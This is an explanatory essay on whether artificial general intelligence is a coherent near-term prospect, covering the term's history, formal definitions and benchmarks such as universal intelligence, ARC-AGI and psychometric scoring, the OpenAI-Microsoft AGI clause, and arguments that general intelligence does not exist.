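# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent near-term prospect? Definitions, forecasts and comparisons with distant technologies

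## What the dispute over artificial general intelligence is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spam filter, does one kind of job. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote AGI into its charter. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, both said in September 2026 that AGI was here, but that neither named a definition or a test. Other researchers expect AGI decades from now, and some think the term doesn't describe anything that could arrive.

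The rough definition doesn't specify which people it refers to, which tasks it covers or how reliably a system must perform them, and money has depended on these details. Under Microsoft's investment deal with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology once OpenAI's board declared AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026), the contract never clearly defined AGI. The companies later added a second trigger, a profit figure reportedly around $100 billion, and then a panel of independent experts to check any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the triggers with fixed dates.

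### Three separate questions

People who disagree about AGI are often answering different questions. One is whether AGI is a definite concept, such that two competent judges looking at the same system would agree on whether it qualifies. Another is whether AGI is near. A third is whether anyone can know beforehand when it will come and what it will be like.

A person can say yes to one of these questions and no to another. In a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the physicist Mark Gubrud gave AGI a fairly exact definition and thought it might come within the first few decades of the 21st century. But Gubrud did not think the form of real systems could be foreseen, and expected them to "evolve through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

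The question of when AGI will arrive depends on whether AGI is a definite concept. If it is not, a date for it can be neither right nor wrong, and someone who rejects the concept has no need to argue about dates, though they may still have views on how fast AI is improving. A clear definition would make a forecast meaningful but would not tell us when AGI will arrive.

In 2023, a research team said it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the team and its critics largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. The paper borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an "essentially contested concept", a word, usually from politics, art or morality, that competent speakers permanently disagree about because it both describes and praises.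 If "intelligence" is such a word, people will keep disagreeing about whether models have it even as the models improve.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over artificial general intelligence to people using different definitions without saying so. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked. The researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, it was 2116, 69 years later. But Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different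 conclusions even when they share a definition, so agreeing on definitions would not end the dispute.

### Where the term came from

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s for a project that aimed at the whole of human intelligence. This proved hard, and during the 1970s and 1980s most of the field moved to specific problems and special-purpose solutions, as the AI researcher Pei Wang (2007) recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026. The few who kept the original aim hurt their reputations somewhat by doing so. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told the science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase".

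Gubrud's 1997 paper came from outside that circle and was about arms control. Gubrud feared that molecular manufacturing and fully automated military production would set off an unstable arms race. The paper's phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence", which hardly anyone noticed, meant AI at least as complex and fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and fit for almost any job in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

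Around 2002 another group coined the term again. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too provocative. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends to ask for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Peter Voss gave a slightly different account, telling an interviewer for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. The term "strong AI" already existed, but it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, which seemed rude to the makers of systems like the chess champion Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new name also echoed the "g factor", the general ability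 that psychologists take IQ tests to measure. Springer published the book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), at the end of November 2006, by which time Gubrud's earlier use had come to light.

The people who chose the name wanted to distinguish their aim from narrow AI, which didn't require them to define when that aim would be achieved. Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Pennachin and Goertzel also observed in the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, that human intelligence is "not all that general", since so much of it serves vision, movement and social life. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to the contrast with narrow AI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s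 the Finish Line?*, she complains that it arbitrarily split the field into serious people and triflers, when some of the "trifling" work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

Since then the meaning has drifted, and many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence or consciousness. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is, which the newer usage confuses. A pocket calculator outperforms any human but only at arithmetic, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Some people avoid the term. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, finds it too much like science fiction and prefers "powerful AI". Huxiu reports that he expects powerful AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

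### How current systems work, and how people measure them

Most claims that AGI is near rest on one family of systems, large language models. The researchers who adopted the term in the 2000s were mostly working on other designs, and Wang complains that the public now treats "AGI" and "language model" as synonyms.

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that engineers call parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the developers feed it enormous amounts of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word (a token), and the training procedure nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next would have scored a little higher. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In symbols, for a text of N tokens:

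loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(the token that actually came next)

With logarithms to base 2, a model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit on that token, and one that gave it an eighth has a loss of 3 bits. Predicting tokens well requires knowing grammar and a lot about the world, which is why a system trained on such a narrow task can end up answering questions on almost anything.

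A second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into something useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that improvements were increasingly coming from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

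Finally, developers put the model to work as an agent. Ordinary software runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, perhaps to search the web or run code, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to generate the next step. This can continue for hours or days. People who ask whether AGI is here are usually judging this whole system, including its tools, and the model alone would do worse.

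Scaling means improving models by training them with more computing power, data and parameters. Its attraction is regularity. Over a wide range, pretraining loss has followed a curve of roughly this form, where C is the computing power spent on training and E, A and b are constants that researchers fit to past results:

loss ≈ E + A / C^b

The loss cannot fall below E, because some of any text is unpredictable. Because b is small, each further step down requires a multiple of the computing power used for the last. The curve is a good guide to the loss of the next, larger model, but a much poorer guide to what that model will be able to do, since the formula does not measure abilities such as proving a theorem or running a shop.

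People score and compare the abilities of AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. Questions also leak into training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

A time horizon is meant to avoid the ceiling by measuring task length in hours. Evaluators time skilled people on tasks of many lengths, run the model on the same tasks, and find the length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The hours are how long people take, and the model may take far less or far more time. The result depends heavily on the stated rate. For GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the September claims, Huxiu gives a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. Someone who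 needs work they can depend on and someone who wants a first draft to check could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from those figures.

None of these measures works well for current systems, whose abilities are jagged, meaning that they get superhuman results on some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. The February 2026 safety report described models that excel in complex settings but fail to count objects. According to Huxiu's summary, researchers at Google DeepMind place current models above most people in mathematics, factual memory and pattern recognition, but below them in learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading social situations. In people these abilities tend to go together, and the everyday idea of "human level" assumes that they do. Judging a jagged system against that level requires deciding whether great strength in some abilities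 makes up for serious weakness in others.

The possibility of recursive self-improvement bears on every guess about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. In this process, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Gubrud's paper already discussed it, using the writer Vernor Vinge's term "technological singularity". If the loop takes effect, extrapolating from years when humans did the research could badly underestimate later progress. The effect could also be weak, for example because experiments still need scarce computing power. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI is speeding up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and AI companies are in the best position to observe it.

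### Why people argue by comparison

Calculating a date for AGI would require a measure of general intelligence, a threshold at which a system qualifies, and a law for how the measure grows with computing power, data or research effort. Scaling laws describe how pretraining loss changes with computing power and data, but nobody has shown how to convert loss into a measure of general intelligence, and there is no agreed threshold.

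In his May 2024 essay *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans contrasts language models with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and of rockets. Given the weight, thrust and fuel, Isaac Newton could in principle have worked out whether the rocket would reach the moon. People can see that language models are improving, he writes, but they do not know how far the models are from AGI.

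Evans thinks this is why talk about AGI keeps turning to analogies. If AGI is like nuclear fission, people know what to expect and what to do. But the choice of analogy can decide the forecast. Likening today's researchers to stone-age toolmakers dreaming of guns puts AGI thousands of years away, and likening them to the builders of the first aeroplanes makes it imminent, in both cases before anyone has looked at a single model. Pennachin and Goertzel answered a comparison with perpetual motion machines by saying that well-established physical laws rule those out, while no known science rules out AGI. That seems right, but it shows only that AGI is possible. Expert instinct has not been a reliable guide to timing either. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted AGI in three to eight years.

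Still, the lack of a theory is a stronger reason to doubt precise dates than to doubt that AGI can be built, because people have often built things that worked before they could explain them.

Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind think AGI can be defined and measured by breaking intelligence into separate abilities and comparing machines with people on each. Others call the goal incoherent. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) describe AGI as a vague term that serves the people raising money on it, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed human to refer to. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford have argued since 2023 that AGI is already here, because language models can do things nobody directly trained them to do. Evans holds that neither the timing nor the nature of AGI can be known beforehand. Forecasters reply that trends in computing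 power, investment and scaling help predict the date, even if the margins of error are wide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor decline to treat AI as a potential superintelligence and expect it to change the world as electricity and the internet did.

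## The view that AGI can be defined and measured

People who think AGI can be measured want an operational definition, one that names the test or measurement for deciding whether a system is an AGI. The oldest candidate is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if judges who exchange typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. But the game tests humanness more than intelligence, since the machine has to fake typing errors and hide its speed at arithmetic. The result also depends on the judges. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, mention a judge who took a human contestant for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

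Researchers have since proposed definitions that need no such judges. Their case does not require the everyday word to have one true meaning, because a precise definition lets people find out whether a system qualifies and lets critics say exactly what is wrong with the definition. Legg and Hutter made the second point about their own equation.

### Reward across all environments

Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, and Hutter surveyed some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They expressed this mathematically using the set-up of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one of their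 examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent learns this after some rounds and changes its guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

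There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. IQ tests similarly reward finding the simplest pattern. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Unequal weights also answer critics who cite the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem, that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems, assumes that every problem counts equally. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights would need another justification.

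Nobody can calculate this score, because that would require knowing which program is the shortest description of an environment. Confirming this means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which will eventually stop. People can find short descriptions, but in general they cannot prove that no shorter one exists.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a computable approximation of the measure. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, used each program as an environment, discarded those that ran too long and averaged the rewards that an agent earned. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so they didn't need to weight the environments explicitly. The choice of language affects the result, because environments that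 can be written compactly in it count for more. Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and Prolog to those built from logical rules. Legg and Veness suggested that a complex language should resemble the structure of the real world, but they used a very simple one because such a language would be far harder to build.

The formula ranks agents on a scale from the simplest reflexes to a theoretical optimum but sets no threshold for AGI, so even a perfect calculation would not show whether AGI had arrived. It also makes no reference to human beings, which Legg and Veness count as an advantage.

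### How efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter score an agent on what it achieves, regardless of how. They accept that an absurdly large look-up table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. They also leave computing efficiency out of the definition, pointing out that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

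The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from the opposite judgement. Developers can buy skill with enough training data or program it in beforehand, so a high score on a task reveals little about the intelligence of the system that got it. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Each task contributes roughly this much:

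skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are how much of the solution the system had before it started learning. Experience is how much relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far a solution that works in the test differs from what the system already had and from the simplest solution that would have worked in training. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task, and both have priors of 0.1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.8. If one needs 0.3 of experience and the other needs 0.7, the fraction is 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

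The full formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors, E is experience, ω is the value the evaluator places on the task, and θ is the skill level that counts as solving it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible sequence of training experiences, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that often fails to learn the task scores lower. A look-up table scores badly because its answers are built in and it has nothing left to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes this as a workable definition but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it.

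This formula also depends on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet thought it impractical to quantify everything a system already knows. He advised comparing systems with similar priors on tasks nobody could practise for.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are an attempt to define and measure AGI. In the first, from 2019, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winning entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search, and that the best competition score had reached 53.5% by 2024. In March 2025 the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, introduced a second version with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds, and that year's winner scored 24%. The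 foundation came to believe that the leading models had in effect been trained for both versions. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must find out what the goal is as well as how to reach it. For each level the score is roughly:

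(human actions / AI actions)²

The credit for beating people is capped. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, but only people who finished a level count towards its baseline, and a game could qualify if two of the ten completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means that some people solved each one, which is a higher standard than the average person's performance.

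The foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Failing its games rules a system out as AGI in this sense, but no finite set of games can establish that a system qualifies, because one that masters them might still fail at something else, as the foundation acknowledges. This limit matters in practice because scores rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% or more for GPT-6 Astra in September, according to the AGI Society.

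Michael Timothy Bennett, in a 2025 overview of the field, also treats intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". This description is appealing because scientists keep meeting problems that nobody could have practised. However, it sets a standard that most people don't meet, since they are not scientists.

### Valuable work and levels of performance

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by output rather than learning, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires deciding whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and whether the humans are average workers or the best ones. Which work counts as valuable also changes over time, partly because the price of work tends to fall when machines can do it cheaply.

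OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. Its undated page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention the economy. Fortune (2025) describes a public definition under which AGI does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. A system that only matched humans could meet the definition Fortune describes but not the charter's. The charter also counts work such as plumbing, which a definition limited to cognitive tasks excludes.

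In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified AI systems by generality and performance instead of asking only whether they are AGI. Generality is either narrow or general, and performance is measured against people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult. The next two levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the highest requires outperforming everyone. A modern chess engine, for example, is superhuman but narrow. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recounts, the paper rated leading language models as "emerging AGI". It used "competent AGI" for what most people had meant by AGI, a level no public system had reached.

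A grid like this makes the comparison group explicit, but placing a system on it still requires a list of tasks. The later framework from Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly supplies one. It assesses systems ability by ability and produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which grew out of a century of factor analysis. This statistical method is used to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, and each group is taken as a sign of an underlying ability. The team included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of companies'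 claims about language models.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, so a system with a total of 100 is an AGI. These are the scores that the team gave two OpenAI models, both of which newer models have since overtaken:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
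| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a category that includes remembering the gist of a story or film. Developers compensate for that weakness by letting a model keep very long texts in working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think this one fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. One could object that relying on good notes doesn't make people less intelligent, so the workaround should count against a model only on tasks where it fails.

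A score of 100% is a higher bar than the words "well-educated adult" suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it stands for someone who has mastered everything the tests cover, and that a college degree does not imply this. The total scores are also less exact than they look, because people can grade a system by hand from the team's published task descriptions and examples, and two graders can reach different scores. The equal weights are also a choice, as the team acknowledges.

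Legg and Hutter had raised a more basic objection to giving machines human tests. Such tests assume that the test-taker is not a collection of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions, which is a safe assumption about a person but not about a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by defining tasks instead of fixed sets of questions, and by advising evaluators to rephrase questions that a model may have seen in training. This should catch memorised answers, but it would not show that abilities that occur together in people also occur together in machines. The scores for GPT-5 suggest that they often don't.

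### Combining uneven scores

A single score hides this unevenness. Suppose profile A scores 50 on each of ten abilities, while profile B scores 100 on five and 0 on the other five. The arithmetic mean is 50 for both. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 50 for A but 0 for B, because one zero makes the product zero.

The choice of mean expresses a view about whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats this as a matter of degree and uses a formula that covers both means:

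M(p) = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n )^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. As p falls further, the result moves towards the lowest score. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1:

coherence = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

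Profile A stays at 50 for every value of p. Profile B is at 50 when p = 1, 25 when p = 0.5, about 6 when p = 0.25, and 0 when p is 0 or less. Profile B's coherence score is about 12.

When Fourati applied this stricter measure to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4's score fell from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's fell from 58% to 24%. (Fourati gives 58% as GPT-5's plain average, while the original paper gives 57%.) The improvement between the two models is still large.

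These numbers depend heavily on individual scores and on how zeros are handled. The formula is undefined when p is negative and any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. That is the only reason GPT-5 gets a geometric mean of 16 in the paper, when its zero for memory storage should make the result 0. If that score rose from 0% to 30%, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60, but its true geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54. Fourati argues that 24% is the more realistic figure because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different units, and GPT-5 would have scored lower on harder puzzles.

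A profoundly deaf mathematician could score 0 for auditory processing and therefore have a geometric mean of 0 across the ten abilities, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia. How much a gap matters depends on which ability is missing and what the system is for, which is a good reason to follow their recommendation to publish the whole profile of scores along with the total.

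### Why the definitions give different answers

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applied the main kinds of definition to one claim, that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychology or skill acquisition. It could not be judged under the economic definition, for lack of evidence about how far AI was replacing labour. Only one person did the scoring, and others might judge some cases differently. But it is unsurprising that the results differ between definitions, since the definitions measure different quantities.

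A system that knows everything a good lawyer knows but cannot learn a new card game would rate well if AGI is defined by performance and badly if it is defined by the ability to learn. Whether performance or learning matters more depends on how closely the system's future work resembles the work in its training data. The rating also depends on the comparison group, because a model can be better than the median skilled adult at a task but worse than an expert.

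Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish mental abilities from economic output. They reserve the term "replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. An AGI that meets their definition could be too expensive to replace anyone. The charter's plural "systems" could also cover a thousand specialised programs that together outperform people at most work, even if none of them is general. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with abilities that several systems have shown.

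Some of these differences are reasonable, because people need definitions for different purposes. Legg and Hutter wanted a theory that would apply to any agent, however unlike a human. Chollet wanted to steer research away from amassing training data, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to find out what current models lack. An economist interested in jobs would find something like the charter's wording more useful than a test of how well a model remembers films. It is harder to write a definition for a contract, which needs a threshold that two parties with opposed interests will both accept.

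### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the wording of the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft through the companies' own statements. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and OpenAI's charter contained the public definition of AGI. Fortune reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

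In December 2024 the news site The Information reported how the profit test worked, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the charter's wording, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

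The reported condition was the ability to generate the profits, which still calls for a judgement, even if a sum of money looks easier to verify than intelligence. Profits also depend on prices, costs and competitors. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a very capable system could have failed the test for years. A product could also pass without being generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which generates billions.

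The agreement OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 introduced the expert panel but made less depend on its verdict. Microsoft kept access to models and products through 2032, even if they reached AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft's exclusive rights still ended with AGI, so the panel's verdict would have been worth a lot of money. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed.

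Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI stopped relying on it. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, it has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder reports that it is gone. The announcement does not mention AGI. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles for the company. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they focus less on a future AGI than the charter did and more on present concerns.

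The companies' choice of a date is only weak evidence that AGI cannot be defined. They may have had other reasons to renegotiate, since the new deal also lets OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and a date is easier to enforce than almost any technical threshold. But the choice suggests that none of the available definitions was precise enough, or acceptable enough to both sides, to be worth keeping in the contract.

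## The view that AGI is not a coherent goal

Some researchers think that better wording could not have fixed the AGI clause, because the goal itself is confused. They give different reasons. Some argue that nothing has general intelligence, including humans. Others say that "AGI" has so many meanings that a claim about it is neither true nor false unless it specifies which one is meant. Still others object that AI can keep becoming more general without ever reaching an important threshold. A good reply to one of these objections may not answer the others.

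### Whether humans are generally intelligent

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He gives the example of chess, where playing well means searching a huge tree of possible moves. People don't have enough memory for that, so machines beat them easily. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun suggested that people overlook such limits because they are unaware of the problems they can't imagine.

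Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, develop the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). People call humans general either because an educated adult can do many kinds of things, or because humans can specialise in almost anything. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, since they measure the range of human abilities by human standards. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is good only by human standards, since programs that are not particularly hard to write play far better. Many animals also do things that people cannot do well, such as finding their way by echo.

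Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universally intelligent system would do well in every environment that a computer program could describe, which is what Legg and Hutter's formula measures. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that the brain's design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares brains and large AI models to Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. He accepts that any real system must specialise to some degree in the problems it meets. He also finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the 747.

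Goldfeder and colleagues respond that time, memory and attention are never unlimited, so people can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. This is true of people, but also of every machine. Suppose a problem is a rule that assigns yes or no to every string of 100 bits. There are 2^100 such strings, and so 2^(2^100) possible rules. A system would need about 10^30 bits of memory to store whichever rule it was given. Nothing that anyone could build is general by that standard, so it cannot distinguish a person from a pocket calculator. Hassabis's standard is too loose, because with unlimited time and memory an old laptop could also run any program. People usually want to know how wide a range of tasks a system can learn with the resources it has, and how quickly. This is a matter of degree, and humans do far better on it than calculators or chess engines.

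Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with a similar goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", by which they mean AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. They reject existing definitions of AGI as unachievable, inconsistent or impossible to assess, but their own definition doesn't settle which tasks count as useful. It also demands more than most definitions of AGI do, so their objection is mainly to the word "general".

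### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. In the version for learning from examples, every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen cases across all possible problems. For problems with yes-or-no answers, that average is 50%, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*.

There are eight ways, for example, to label three photographs as "cat" or "not cat". If a learner sees the right labels for two of the photographs, two of the eight labellings still fit, one with a cat in the third photograph and one without. If all eight were equally likely to begin with, the two examples are no help with the third photograph, and any method of guessing is right half the time. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general calculation. With n possible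 inputs, k possible answers and m examples seen, k^(n−m) rules fit the examples. Of these, k^(n−m−1) give any particular answer to a new case, so the probability of that answer is:

k^(n−m−1) / k^(n−m) = 1/k

This is the same as it was before the learner saw any examples.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no feasible definition of AGI can cover everything computable. They add that a system with limited energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. This is a good argument against a machine that does well at every possible problem. But under the theorem, specialists have no advantage over generalists, because they also average 50% across all possible problems. Any learner that beats this average does so because the problems it faces are not a random sample of all possible problems.

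*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates how strange the assumption of equal likelihood is. If every sequence of sky colours were equally likely, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

Real problems have patterns that most possible problems lack. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. Yet Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks could greatly compress the labels in a varied set of real datasets. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single learner with a preference for simple patterns can do well in many unrelated fields.

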